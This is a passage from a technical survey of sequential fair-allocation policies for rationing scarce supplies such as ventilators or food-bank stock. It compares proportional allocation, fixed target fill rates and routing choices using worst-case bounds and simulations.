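Pricing theorists usually draw such a distribution as a revenue curve, which plots revenue against the chance of a sale. The price is the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the curve. In the rationing problem, the worst curve rises with slope 1 until the chance of a sale reaches B and is flat after that. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (2015), which Niazadeh wrote with Hartline and three others, contains a similar argument. It measures how much revenue a seller with several buyers can lose by offering them all the same price, and finds the worst cases among distributions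 with triangular revenue curves.

### The worst case when expected demand equals supply

At µ = 1, B is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Total demand is 0 with probability 0.414. Otherwise, with probability 0.586, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2.414. The average of that range is 1.707, so the overall mean is 0.586 × 1.707 ≈ 1.

| Target τ | Largest total demand it can cover | Chance that supply is sufficient | Score |
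|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.414 | 2.414 | 1 | 0.414 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.828 | 0.414 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.592 | 0.414 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.414 |

For any target fill rate τ from 0.414 to 1, the chance that supply is sufficient is 0.414/τ, so the target times this chance is always 0.414. A planner therefore gets the same score whether they promise everyone 41% of their demand, which they can always deliver, or full coverage, which they can deliver only when nobody needs much.

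When µ is large, B is close to 1/(2µ), and total demand is spread almost evenly between 0 and 2µ. Total demand has the same distribution in the example of the storm that can stop after any of a large number of towns, where no policy can achieve a ratio above about 1/2. So adapting the fill rate hardly raises the guarantee when there are many agents and supply is very scarce.

### The tiny last agent

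The score in the table assumes that the lowest fill rate is 0 whenever the target fails, which is too pessimistic if one agent has all the demand. With a target of 1, the score in that case is about 0.78, because an agent whose demand D exceeds the supply still gets the whole supply and has a fill rate of 1/D.

Manshadi and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption true by adding a second agent who always needs a small amount, εµ, and multiplying agent 1's demand by 1 − ε to keep mean total demand at µ. If agent 1 uses up the supply, agent 2 gets nothing and the lowest fill rate is 0. As ε shrinks to zero, the score of the best target tends to B. With more agents, the first n − 1 can divide agent 1's demand between them, so the guarantee is the same for every n of at least 2.

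PPA avoids this problem. Once agent 1 has stated its demand, the planner also knows agent 2's, so it gives both the same fill rate, which is the hindsight optimum. At µ = 1, PPA's score is close to 0.414 × (1 + log 2.414) = 0.78, almost twice what any fixed target achieves.

A non-adaptive policy can also do well on this distribution. With ε = 1%, the planner could announce that agent 1 will get its full demand up to a cap of 0.99 and that agent 2 will get everything it needs. This rule scores about 0.78 too. Most of the loss on this distribution therefore comes from requiring the same percentage for every size of demand, not from committing in advance. Theorem 3 applies only to policies with fixed target rates, and Manshadi and colleagues do not derive the guarantee for the wider non-adaptive class.

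#### Would a different target for each agent help?

Manshadi and colleagues argue that a planner who fixes a separate target for each agent gets no better guarantee than by using the lowest target for everyone. If every agent needs something, this holds on each path, because the lowest fill rate cannot exceed the lowest target and the higher targets only use up the supply faster.

Separate targets can help if an agent may need nothing. In the worst case at µ = 1, if the planner sets a target of 0.414 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, the lowest fill rate is 1 when agent 1 needs nothing and 0.414 otherwise, for an average of 0.66. But replacing agent 1's zero demand with a tiny positive one removes this gain. Agent 1 then never gets more than its target, the mean hardly changes, and the best score drops back to about 0.414. Separate targets therefore don't improve the guarantee, although they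 may raise the score on a particular distribution.

### What the planner has to know

The best target depends on the whole distribution of total demand, whereas PPA requires only averages, updated at each arrival. But a planner with a fixed target doesn't need to know how demand is divided among agents or correlated across them, and has no forecasts to update.

A planner who knows only the mean of total demand, µ, can set a target fill rate of 1/(2µ). By Markov's inequality, total demand exceeds 2µ at most half the time, so the planner meets this target at least half the time and scores at least 1/(4µ). For µ of 1 or more, that is a quarter of the deterministic benchmark.

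No single target chosen from µ alone can guarantee more than 1/(4µ). For a target τ below 1/µ, total demand could be just over 1/τ with probability about τµ and almost zero otherwise. With a tiny last agent, the score is then about τ(1 − τµ), which is at most 1/(4µ). For a target above 1/µ, total demand could be µ for certain, so supply would always run out. Knowing only averages, the planner can therefore guarantee half of the benchmark by adapting but only a quarter with a fixed target.

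### Fixed amounts

A planner who fixes amounts instead of percentages can do far worse. Manshadi and colleagues prove that the best fixed-allocation policy has an ex-post guarantee of

- max(1, µ) × (1 − nµ/4) when nµ is below 2,
- max(1, µ)/(nµ) when nµ is 2 or more.

With at least two agents and µ of 1 or more, the guarantee is 1/n. Even when the agents need only half the supply on average, it falls from 0.75 for two agents to 0.2 for ten and 0.04 for fifty.

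When nµ ≥ 2, the worst case is of the same kind as the earlier bad case for fixed reserves. One agent chosen at random needs µ and the others need nothing. The agents' amounts add up to at most 1, so the chosen agent's amount averages at most 1/n, and the expected lowest fill rate is at most 1/(nµ). When nµ < 2, a randomly chosen agent needs 2/n with probability nµ/2, and otherwise no agent needs anything.

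Reserving 1/n of the supply for each agent achieves the guarantee. No agent needs more than the total demand D, so every fill rate is at least min(1, 1/(nD)). This bound is the fill rate of a single agent whose expected demand is nµ times its supply. The convex function h from the proof of ex-ante fairness gives the lower bound for this one-agent problem, and h(nµ) matches the formula above.

For fifty states that together need twice the supply on average, the guarantees are 0.51 with PPA, 0.47 with the best target and 0.02 with the best fixed amounts. The 0.02 is for an emergency in which a single state has all the need, which is more concentrated than a pandemic. But a formula based on the census has the same weakness, because the planner cannot move supplies from states that turn out to need little to those that need a lot.

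## How do the policies do when demand is not the worst case?

A fairness guarantee describes only the worst-case demand, so it does not show how much better than its guarantee a policy does on the demand a planner is likely to meet, or which of two policies does better there. It also leaves out how much total demand varies, which is usually measured by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Total demand has a coefficient of variation of about 0.58 in a storm that can stop after any of a large number of towns, and above 0.57 in every worst case for the best fixed target.

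A food bank on a regular route usually faces much less variation. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports 2019 attendance at sites served by the Food Bank for the Southern Tier of New York. A senior living complex in Ithaca averaged 25.9 people per visit with a standard deviation of 3.3, a coefficient of variation of 0.13. The largest site, in Avoca, averaged 314.6 with a standard deviation of 57.3, a coefficient of 0.18. If no site on a route is more variable than Avoca, the coefficient for the whole route cannot exceed 0.18, however closely the sites' demands are correlated. This is because the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations.

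### Fixed targets when total demand varies little

A target-fill-rate policy fails only when total demand D is much higher than expected, so limiting the variation in D should improve the policy's guarantee. Manshadi and colleagues calculate by how much. Let µ be the mean of D, assume µ ≥ 1, and let x = τµ be the target fill rate τ relative to 1/µ. The policy meets its target whenever D is at most 1/τ = µ/x, so its ratio to the deterministic benchmark is at least x × P(D ≤ µ/x). D exceeds µ/x only when it exceeds its mean by more than µ(1 − x)/x.

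Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how often that can happen. A random variable with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by δ or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + δ²). If the coefficient of variation is at most c, then σ is at most cµ, and µ cancels. The ratio is therefore at least

x(1 − x)² / ( (1 − x)² + c²x² ).

The planner picks the x between 0 and 1 that maximizes this expression. When µ is below 1, x can be at most µ, and the bound is this expression divided by µ.

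| Coefficient of variation of total demand | Best target, relative to 1/µ | Guaranteed ratio for µ of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

At a coefficient of 0.47, the bound is no better than the 0.414 that the best target guarantees at µ = 1 for any demand. At 0.3 it reaches 1/2, which is PPA's guarantee when there are very many agents, so below 0.3 a fixed target has the higher guarantee. This threshold depends on the number of agents and on scarcity. With four agents and µ = 1, PPA guarantees 0.6, and a fixed target can match that only if the coefficient is below about 0.175. With very many agents and µ = 0.5, a fixed target can match PPA if the coefficient is below 0.58.

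The bound is cautious because Cantelli's inequality uses the worst distribution for each target separately, and no single distribution need be that bad for all of them. If total demand is normally distributed with a coefficient of variation of 0.1, the best target achieves a ratio of about 0.82, compared with 0.69 in the table.

The comparison with PPA is also uneven because the fixed target's bound covers only low-variance demand, while PPA's bound of 1/2 covers all demand. PPA might have a higher guarantee for low-variance demand alone.

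With many agents, it does not. Suppose agent 1 always needs 0.9, and agents 2 and 3 then need (0, 0), (0.1, 0) or (0.1, 0.1) with equal probability. Total demand is 0.9, 1 or 1.1, so µ is 1 and the coefficient of variation is only 0.08. PPA meets agent 1's need in full and keeps 0.1, the average combined need of the other two. If agent 2 needs 0.1, it gets two thirds of that amount, and if agent 3 also needs 0.1, it gets one third. The lowest fill rate averages 2/3. With a fixed target fill rate of 0.9, the supply is enough in all three cases, so the lowest fill rate is always 0.9.

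The last agents in this example form a scaled-down version of the worst case for µ = 1. Replacing agents 2 and 3 with many agents who follow the same pattern pushes PPA's score towards 1/2, and shrinking all their needs makes the coefficient of variation as small as we like. PPA does badly because it reserves only enough for the last agents' average demand, and their actual demand can be very uncertain even if it is a tiny part of the total.

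The same thing happens at the end of any long route. Suppose supply is scarce and each site independently needs either 0.5 or 1.5 times the average, with equal odds. Under PPA, the supply left for the last site is enough to meet the average need at the previous site's fill rate. If the last site needs 1.5 times the average, its fill rate is two thirds of the previous one. This loss does not shrink as the route gets longer, so PPA's ratio stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The best fixed target's ratio tends to 1, because the coefficient of variation of total demand falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sites. Even if each site's demand has a standard deviation as large as its mean, twelve independent sites bring the coefficient below 0.3.

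### Four groups of states

A planner has more to gain from adapting when there are only a few large agents. In the conference version of their paper, Manshadi and colleagues simulate the four groups of states from the April 2020 forecasts of intensive care shortages. They assume the groups' demands are normally distributed and give each pair of groups the same correlation, between 0 and 0.75. They run 10,000 simulations for each setting.

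The table shows the average ex-post ratios when expected demand is twice the supply. The coefficients of variation are calculated from the paper's means and standard deviations, and the fourth column gives the Cantelli bound for each coefficient.

| Correlation between groups | Coefficient of variation of total demand | PPA | Bound for the best target | Best target | Dynamic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
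| 0 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

PPA beats the best target in every row, even though every coefficient is below 0.3. The threshold comes from comparing the policies' guarantees, and both policies do much better here than they guarantee. PPA's guarantee for four agents at µ = 2 is 0.625.

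Correlation has opposite effects on the two policies. It makes total demand more variable, which lowers the chance that the supply can meet a fixed target. It also lets PPA use the first group's needs to infer those of later groups. At µ = 1, however, PPA gains almost nothing from correlation and scores 0.85 or 0.86 throughout, because a planner who learns that later demand will be low cannot raise a fill rate above 1. More correlation also makes large shortages more likely.

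### A simulated epidemic

Normal distributions with equal correlations are convenient to assume, but they do not model an epidemic. In the later version of the paper, Manshadi and colleagues generate the demands from an SEIR model, a standard epidemiological model that divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people. Four locations of 1,000 people each lie in a line. At the start, 0.01% of the people in Location 1 have been exposed, and nobody else has. The epidemic spreads down the line because 1.5% of people's contacts are with a neighbouring location, while the rest are within their own.

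Each run draws its own initial contact rate, and on average an infected person at first infects about four others. The contact rate then follows a random walk, which represents changes in behaviour, government measures, the seasons and the virus. A location's demand is the largest share of its population that is infectious at any one time. The four locations peak about three weeks apart, always in the same order, and a high peak in Location 1 is usually followed by high peaks in the others. The coefficient of variation of total demand is 0.662, more than twice the 0.3 threshold.

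The planner's supply equals average total demand, so µ is 1 and the deterministic benchmark is 1. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, with waste as a share of the supply. In the last four columns, the planner uses a wrong epidemic model.

| Policy | Ex-post score | Waste | Score, demand overestimated | Waste | Score, demand underestimated | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | 0.782 | 0.7% | 0.776 | 1.0% | 0.778 | 0.8% |
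| Best fixed target | 0.544 | 0 | 0.469 | 22.4% | 0.544 | 0 |
| Dynamic program | 0.785 | 1.1% | 0.783 | 1.6% | 0.744 | 1.4% |
| Hindsight optimum | 0.831 | 0 | 0.831 | 0 | 0.831 | 0 |

PPA does about 30% better than its guarantee of 0.60. It also scores 44% higher than the best fixed target and reaches 94% of the hindsight optimum.

Most of PPA's shortfall from the benchmark would occur under any policy. Even an allocator who knows every peak in advance loses 0.169, because total demand sometimes exceeds the supply and surpluses in other runs cannot offset the shortage. PPA loses only another 0.049, of which the dynamic program recovers 0.003. The dynamic program's grid has only 50 demand levels, so the true optimal online policy may score slightly more, but it cannot score more than the 0.831 of the allocator who knows every peak. The dynamic program's ex-ante score is nearly 5% lower than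 PPA's.

The best fixed target is 1, which is first come, first served. It wastes nothing, but in many runs the stock is gone before demand peaks at the last location. A lower target would make the stock last in more of these runs, but would lower the fill rate in all the runs where there is enough for everyone.

#### What happens if the forecast is wrong

In the test with overestimated demand, the planner overestimates how much the contact rate drifts upwards and expects about 25% too much demand on average. It then sets the fixed target at 0.492 instead of 1, and more than a fifth of the supply goes unused while people still need it. PPA's score hardly changes.

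Manshadi and colleagues give two different ranges for the true drift in the preprint. The list of parameters has −0.008 to 0.002 per day, while the description of the test has −0.08 to 0.02, with a wrong range of −0.05 to 0.05. The smaller numbers are more plausible, because a drift of −0.08 a day would cut contacts by 90% within a month, and the epidemic would die out before it reached the later locations. The wrong range is probably also printed ten times too large. This doesn't affect the scores, but anyone repeating the test needs the correct values.

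In the other test, the planner underestimates how long infections last by 20% and demand by about 25%. The dynamic program's performance drops most because it gives too much to early locations, and in some runs the lowest fill rate ends up near zero. The best target is still 1, so its score stays the same. Manshadi and colleagues also tested similar errors in the opposite direction and report that PPA did no worse.

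PPA is probably robust here because the planner corrects the forecast at each stop, using only the simulated epidemics whose early peaks are closest to the observed ones. A model that gets the average size of an epidemic wrong can therefore still predict later peaks reasonably well from the early ones. The tests are fairly mild in that the planner always uses an SEIR model with the right four locations in the right order, and only one parameter is wrong at a time. A forecast that missed the link between locations altogether would be a harder test, because PPA relies on that link.

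### Many small, independent demands

The simulations have four agents. When a truck makes a hundred stops with independent demands, even a good ratio such as 0.9 is not very informative, because the planner can get arbitrarily close to 1. It then makes more sense to ask how fast the gap to 1 closes.

Sinclair and colleagues study this for a truck that makes T stops. A random number of people Nₜ is waiting at stop t, and the planner gives each of them the same amount Xₜ. Supply B grows in proportion to T, so the average amount per person stays constant. In the simplest case there is one good, and a person can always use more of it. If the planner knew the total headcount N, everyone would get B/N. The paper measures three gaps:

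- Hindsight envy is the largest difference between the amounts that any two people receive.
- Counterfactual envy is the largest difference between what anyone receives and B/N.
- Inefficiency is the supply left over at the end.

Leftovers matter more in this model than under the ex-post score. A planner who maximises the lowest fill rate can leave all the remaining supply at the last stop without lowering that rate. Here, doing so would make the people at the last stop better off than everyone else and so create envy.

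Suppose the headcounts are independent and vary by a limited amount. The total then typically differs from its mean by about √T, which is small compared with a total of order T. The fair amount B/N therefore varies by about 1/√T, and because the planner has to commit at the first stop, no policy can keep counterfactual envy below that order. A policy that keeps either kind of envy below L must also, with at least a constant probability, leave supply of order min(√T, 1/L) unused.

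The 1/L comes from the end of the route. When k stops are left, their total headcount can exceed its mean by about √k, so the planner must hold back roughly that much extra supply. If the headcount turns out to be average, the planner can use up the extra supply only by raising allocations by at most L per person, which uses about kL over k stops. At least √k − kL is left, which is largest at k = 1/(4L²), where it equals 1/(4L). With L = 0.1, for example, the amount wasted depends on the last 25 stops.

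#### A policy with guardrails

Sinclair and colleagues match these limits, up to constants and logarithmic factors, with a policy called Guarded-Hope. The planner first computes a safe amount, low enough that the supply will almost certainly cover everyone, and a higher amount that exceeds it by about L. At each stop the planner hands out the higher amount if the supply left afterward would still cover the safe amount for a cautious estimate of the number of people yet to come. Otherwise people get the safe amount.

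The table compares it with two policies that give everyone the same amount. The last column sets T = 1,000 and ignores constants and logarithms, so only the differences between its rows are meaningful.

| Policy | Hindsight envy | Counterfactual envy | Leftover supply | Leftover for 1,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe amount | 0 | T^(−1/2) | T^(1/2) | 32 |
| Always a more cautious amount | 0 | T^(−1/3) | T^(2/3) | 100 |
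| Guarded-Hope with L = T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/3) | T^(1/3) | 10 |

The second and third policies are equally far from the fair amount, but Guarded-Hope leaves much less over because it allows envy up to a set limit in order to use up the stock. It also reserves more than the average future demand requires, which PPA does not. In simulations with the food bank's data, Sinclair and colleagues found that Guarded-Hope produced much less waste and envy than heuristics that plan as if future arrivals will equal their averages. The food bank serves 70 sites, and two or three weeks can pass between large shipments. At that scale the constants in the bounds matter as much as the rates, and the theorems don't provide numbers that a driver could use.

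#### Why this does not contradict the limit of one half

If each person needs one unit, a person's fill rate equals the amount they receive. Giving everyone the safe amount then falls short of the deterministic benchmark by only about 1/√T, so the ex-post ratio tends to 1 as the number of stops T grows. Under worst-case demand, by contrast, no policy can keep its ratio a fixed amount above 1/2 as the number of agents grows.

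The two results make different assumptions about how fast a planner's uncertainty shrinks. Sinclair and colleagues show that their proofs work without full independence, as long as the planner can use the arrivals so far to predict the remaining headcount to within about the square root of the number of stops left. The storm violates this condition at every stop. If it has just reached a town and is equally likely to hit any number of further towns from 0 to 100, that number has a standard deviation of about 29. If each of the 100 towns instead had an independent even chance of needing help, the standard deviation would be 5. With twice as many towns ahead, the storm's standard deviation doubles, while the independent one rises by only 41%. The storm's uncertainty therefore stays in proportion to demand, so adding agents does not average it out.

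A planner has to judge which case is closer to their own. In a hurricane or a new epidemic, one common cause drives most of the demand, so the limit of one half is more relevant. On a weekly food route, most of the variation is local, so the additive rates describe the problem better.

### When new supply keeps arriving

A food bank also receives new donations, and this changes the trade-off between envy and waste. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (Onyeze, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) studies a warehouse that can hold M units and runs indefinitely. In each period a random donation arrives, followed by a random number of people, and the manager gives each of them the same amount. If the stock runs out, the manager buys the missing supply elsewhere. If the warehouse is full, the excess is lost. Inefficiency is the long-run average cost of these purchases and losses, and envy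 is the largest difference between the amounts that people receive in any two periods.

If the manager tolerates no envy, everyone must always get the same amount. The best amount is the average donation per person, which gives inefficiency of order 1/M. With any other constant amount, the stock would drift towards empty or full, and inefficiency would not fall as the warehouse grew.

A manager who allows a little envy, Δ, can give each person Δ/2 more than the average when the stock is high and Δ/2 less when it is low. Inefficiency then falls exponentially in Δ × M. No policy can make it fall faster than exponentially, even if demand is perfectly predictable, because the donations are still uncertain.

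A simplified version shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose the stock moves up or down by one unit at a time between 0 and 100. If both moves are equally likely, the stock spends the same share of time at every level, so it is empty about 1% of the time and full equally often. Suppose instead that the manager's adjustments make the stock move towards the middle with probability 0.22 and away from it with probability 0.18. Each level is then 9/11 as likely as the neighbouring level closer to the middle. Empty and full are each fifty levels from the middle, so the stock is empty in about four periods in a million and full equally often.

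With a fixed supply, the leftover falls only in proportion to 1/L, because the planner has to make all corrections by the last stop. A warehouse has no last stop, so small corrections have as long as they need to work. The warehouse model also assumes that an outside source can cover every shortage at a price. That would have been an unsafe assumption for ventilators in the spring of 2020, because new ones took months to produce.

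## What changes when the model's assumptions are relaxed?

The guarantees for a fixed supply no longer apply when new supply keeps arriving. PPA keeps a version of its ex-post guarantee when the planner cares about more than the worst-off agent, rations several goods at once, or chooses the order of visits. It also does so when the planner has to rely on what agents say they need, unless agents can overstate their needs.

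### Caring about more than the worst-off agent

Manshadi and colleagues replace the lowest fill rate with a family of averages, the demand-weighted power means. Each has a parameter α of 0 or more:

U_α = ( Σ (dᵢ/D) × (xᵢ/dᵢ)^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α)),

where D is total demand and the sum runs over all agents. At α = 0, this is the total allocation divided by total demand, so it doesn't matter whose need the planner meets. As with α-fair welfare, α = 1 gives a geometric mean, here a weighted one, and U_α approaches the lowest fill rate as α grows.

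The weights dᵢ/D ensure that equal fill rates are optimal when demands are known. In the earlier example of two sites that need 0.4 and 1.2, the unweighted geometric mean is highest when the sites receive 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted mean is highest when both sites have a fill rate of 62.5%.

PPA's ex-post guarantee holds for every α. To see why, take any path and cut every agent's fill rate down to the lowest one on that path. U_α then equals that lowest fill rate, because an average of equal numbers is the number itself. Restoring the original allocations cannot lower U_α, which never falls when an agent receives more. On every path, therefore, U_α is at least the lowest fill rate, and its expected value is at least the ex-post score. (The preprint's proof treats PPA's bound on the lowest fill rate as if it held on each path. It holds only on average, but the argument needs no more than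 that.)

Nothing in this proof is specific to PPA, so every policy's ex-post guarantee carries over in the same way. The α-fair results relative to hindsight are much less robust, since the guaranteed share drops to 1/n just above α = 1.

Manshadi and colleagues do not show that PPA's guarantee is the best possible for these other averages, and at α = 0 a better guarantee exists. The table uses the storm example with four agents and µ = 2. Each agent the storm reaches needs 0.8, and the deterministic benchmark is 0.5.

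| Policy | Expected score at α = 0 | Expected score at α = 1 | Expected lowest fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | 0.406 | 0.393 | 0.313 |
| First come, first served | 0.589 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| Even split | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

At α = 0, first come, first served matches the hindsight optimum on every path because it hands out as much as the agents can use. Its guarantee therefore equals the single-agent guarantee, which is 3/4 at µ = 1 and 1 for µ ≥ 2. PPA achieves 0.81 of the benchmark on this storm, so its guarantee at α = 0 and µ = 2 is lower than that of first come, first served.

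For large α, no policy can improve much on PPA's guarantee. In the worst cases behind Theorem 1, all agents with a need have the same need, so for α above 1, U_α is below n^(1/(α−1)) times the lowest fill rate. No policy can therefore guarantee more than that factor times the ex-post limit. With four agents and µ = 2, this bound is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.67 at α = 20, while PPA guarantees 0.625.

### Several goods

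In a pandemic, states need masks, gowns and ventilators at the same time. Manshadi and colleagues let each agent demand m goods on arrival, and these demands can be correlated in any way across agents and goods. They measure an agent's utility as a weighted average of its fill rates, with weight λʲ on good j. Good j has supply sʲ and expected total demand µʲ, so its scarcity is µʲ/sʲ.

The planner runs PPA on each good separately. The expected lowest utility is then at least

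Σ λʲ × κ(µʲ/sʲ, n) × min(1, sʲ/µʲ),

where κ is the ex-post limit from Theorem 1. Each good's term is its weight times the ex-post score that PPA guarantees for it alone. The sum is a valid bound because no agent's fill rate for a good is below the lowest fill rate for that good, so no agent's weighted average is below the weighted sum of the lowest rates. The preprint prints max(1, µʲ/sʲ) as the last factor, which must be a slip. With four agents and a scarcity of 2, it would guarantee a fill rate of 1.25.

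No policy can guarantee more, even one that plans all the goods together. To show this, Manshadi and colleagues give every good its worst-case demand and link the goods so that the same agent is the last to need any of them. That agent can be the worst off for every good at once, so treating the goods separately does not weaken the bound.

A planner who has not yet bought the stock can also use the formula to choose the supplies that maximise the guarantee within a budget B, where a unit of good j costs cʲ. Let r be a good's supply divided by its expected demand. The guaranteed score for that good is (n + 1)r/(2n) while r is at most n/(n + 1), and 1 − n/(2(n + 1)r) after that. The score rises linearly at first and then more and more slowly, so the problem is concave and easy to solve.

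Suppose four states need two equally weighted goods, masks and ventilators. Buying the average need costs $1 million for masks and $4 million for ventilators, and the budget is $3 million.

| Plan | Masks, relative to average need | Ventilators, relative to average need | Guaranteed lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Best plan | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.484 |

Under the best plan, the planner buys 60% more masks than the states need on average before buying any ventilators. The guarantee that PPA always secures at least half of the benchmark would alone give a planner no reason to buy masks beyond the average need. Under the full formula, the extra masks have value because demand may exceed its mean.

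The example also shows a weakness of adding up fill rates. A state with all the masks it needs but no ventilators counts as half served, although masks don't help a patient who needs a ventilator. If goods complement each other in this way, the planner needs a different utility function, which these guarantees do not cover.

### Choosing the route

Gao and colleagues let the planner choose the order of visits as well as the allocations, assuming that demands are positive and independent. This fits a food bank, which can choose its truck's route, but not a federal agency, which cannot choose where an epidemic peaks first.

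For a fixed route, the optimal allocation has the threshold form described earlier, and the threshold depends on how much supply is left. Suppose the lowest fill rate so far is 0.5, and three sites remain, including the current one, each needing between 2 and 4 crates. With 6 crates or more, the planner can fill half of every site's demand even if all demands are as high as possible, so the current site always gets half of what it needs. With 3 crates or fewer, the planner always gives it less than half. Between 3 and 6 crates, the decision depends on the current site's demand. Under the forward objective, which ignores the lowest fill rate so far, the planner meets demand in full when it is below the threshold.

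PPA's guarantee holds for any route, even one the driver changes along the way in response to the demands seen so far. Each way of choosing stops produces some joint distribution of the demands in the order visited, with the same expected total, and the guarantee covers every such distribution.

The limit on what other policies can achieve no longer holds if the planner can choose the order of visits, because the planner may be able to visit an informative site first. Suppose the needs of the two towns already exist and a truck can visit them in either order. If it goes to Town 2 first, the planner learns both towns' needs and scores 0.5625, the hindsight optimum. If it goes to Town 1 first, no policy can score more than 0.375.

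#### Leaving the certain site until last

Town 1's need is certain, so visiting it early reveals nothing. Gao and colleagues prove for the ex-post score that if one site's demand is certain and the planner allocates optimally, some optimal route visits that site last. For PPA, they prove this only for three sites, where the other two have the same mean and a symmetric distribution.

A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose the supply is 1, site A always needs 1, and site B needs 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability.

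| Route | Allocation policy | Ex-post score |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | PPA | 0.417 |
| A, then B | Optimal | 0.444 |
| B, then A | PPA | 0.533 |

Improving the allocation on the worse route adds 0.027, while reversing the route and keeping the same policy adds 0.116. On the better route, PPA also reaches the hindsight optimum, because the planner knows both demands before allocating any supply.

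#### The most variable site first

If no site is certain, the natural extension is to visit sites in decreasing order of their coefficient of variation. Gao and colleagues prove that this is optimal for PPA under the ex-post score in two cases, both with only two sites:

- Each site needs µ − k, µ or µ + k, the two extremes are equally likely, and the sites differ only in how likely the middle value is.
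- The two distributions have the same shape and variance, but one is shifted upwards. The planner should visit the site with the smaller mean first.

In the second case, the planner prefers to finish with the large site because demand that exceeds the mean by a given amount lowers the fill rate less there. Under PPA, a last site that needs 1.5 when its mean is 1 gets only two thirds of the previous fill rate, while one that needs 3.5 when its mean is 3 gets 86% of it.

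Lien and colleagues had shown that the optimal allocation follows the rule when there are two sites. Gao and colleagues say that the rule is not optimal in general.

Under the forward objective, even a site whose demand is certain should not always come last. In one counterexample, sites A and B each need 2 or 4 with equal probability, and site C always needs 1. The best route visits C last when the supply is 2 or 9, but second when it is 8. With a supply of 8, the best scores on the two routes are as follows.

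| Route | Forward score | Ex-post score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| A, C, B | 0.958 | 0.944 |

The two objectives differ because the forward objective averages over some demand before taking the minimum. If C comes second, the planner compares A's fill rate with a score that already averages over B's demand, so a bad outcome for B lowers the forward score by less than it lowers the actual minimum.

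A planner can also randomise the route. This cannot improve ex-post fairness, because a random route's score is the average of the scores of the routes it mixes, and at least one of those routes scores at least as well. It can improve ex-ante fairness because, as Ma and colleagues point out, each site's expected fill rate is then averaged over its positions in the route. If the first of two stops has an expected fill rate of 0.8 and the second 0.6, whichever way the truck goes, alternating directions gives both sites 0.7. Ma and colleagues add that driving the same route backwards on half the days adds no distance.

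#### What the simulations found

Gao and colleagues compared policies on 7,776 small instances with three to six sites, using eight discrete demand distributions. Supply ranged from a tenth of expected demand to the highest possible demand. They measured efficiency as the share of supply the planner handed out. Their ex-post gap is the difference between the highest and lowest fill rates, averaged over runs. Their ex-ante gap compares the sites' expected fill rates.

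When the planner optimises both route and allocation, the choice of objective makes a moderate difference. At about 95% efficiency, the ex-post objective reduces the ex-post gap by about 3% compared with the forward objective, and the forward objective reduces the ex-ante gap by about 5% compared with the ex-post objective. Their recommendation to use the forward objective for weekly rounds is based on these differences.

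Raising the lowest fill rate did not always bring fill rates closer together. As supply rose from 10% to 60% of expected demand, both objectives improved steadily, but the ex-post gap grew to 25% and the ex-ante gap to 7%. This is partly because most fill rates are close to zero when there is almost no supply, so they cannot differ much.

Gao and colleagues separated the effects of routing and allocation by comparing the joint optimum with two policies on the worst fixed route, the optimal allocation and PPA. On that route, the allocation optimised for the ex-post objective had about the same ex-post gap as PPA, while the allocation optimised for the forward objective had a gap up to 8% larger. PPA's ex-ante gap was also up to 3% smaller at some supply levels. Optimising the route as well reduced the ex-post gap by up to 10%, with the largest reduction when supply was half of expected demand.

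Gao and colleagues conclude that routing matters more than allocation. Their results support this for the gaps, but they compare against the worst possible route, so the gain over a typical route would be smaller. The objectives themselves improved by at most 2% from PPA on the worst route to the joint optimum. In these simulations, neither routing nor allocation mattered much for a planner who cares only about the expected lowest fill rate.

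The practical recommendation is PPA-deCV, a heuristic in which the planner sorts the sites by decreasing coefficient of variation before departure and then uses PPA along the way. On the 4,608 instances where the sites differ and the rule gives a definite order, its ex-post gap was almost the same as that of the joint optimum for the ex-post objective. Its ex-ante gap was up to 3% smaller than that of either joint optimum, which is possible because those policies maximise a minimum rather than minimise the gap.

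A food bank can calculate the order from its attendance records. Of the two sites whose attendance figures appear earlier, Avoca (coefficient 0.18) would come before the senior living complex in Ithaca (0.13). But the model leaves out the cost of driving, and a difference that small would hardly justify a detour.

### When agents report their own need

PPA gives agents a reason to exaggerate their needs. Suppose the supply is 1, agent 1 truly needs 1, and the planner expects later agents to need 1 in total. If agent 1 tells the truth, it receives 1/2. If it reports a need of 2, it receives 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. In the table, agent 2 then truthfully reports a need of 1.

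| Agent 1's reported need | Agent 1's allocation | Fill rate that the planner calculates for agent 1 | Agent 2's fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the planner's records, the two fill rates are equal in every row, so the policy appears to work perfectly even though agent 2 loses most of its share. When the report is 2, the true lowest fill rate is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

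Agent 1's incentive to exaggerate depends on how the planner's forecast responds to the report. If the planner believes that later need is always c times agent 1's need, a report of d leads to an allocation of d/(d + cd) = 1/(1 + c), whatever d is. Exaggerating raises the forecast by the same proportion as the report, so agent 1 gains nothing. If the forecast falls when agent 1 reports more, agent 1 gains more from exaggerating than in the table.

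#### Proportional rules in supply chains

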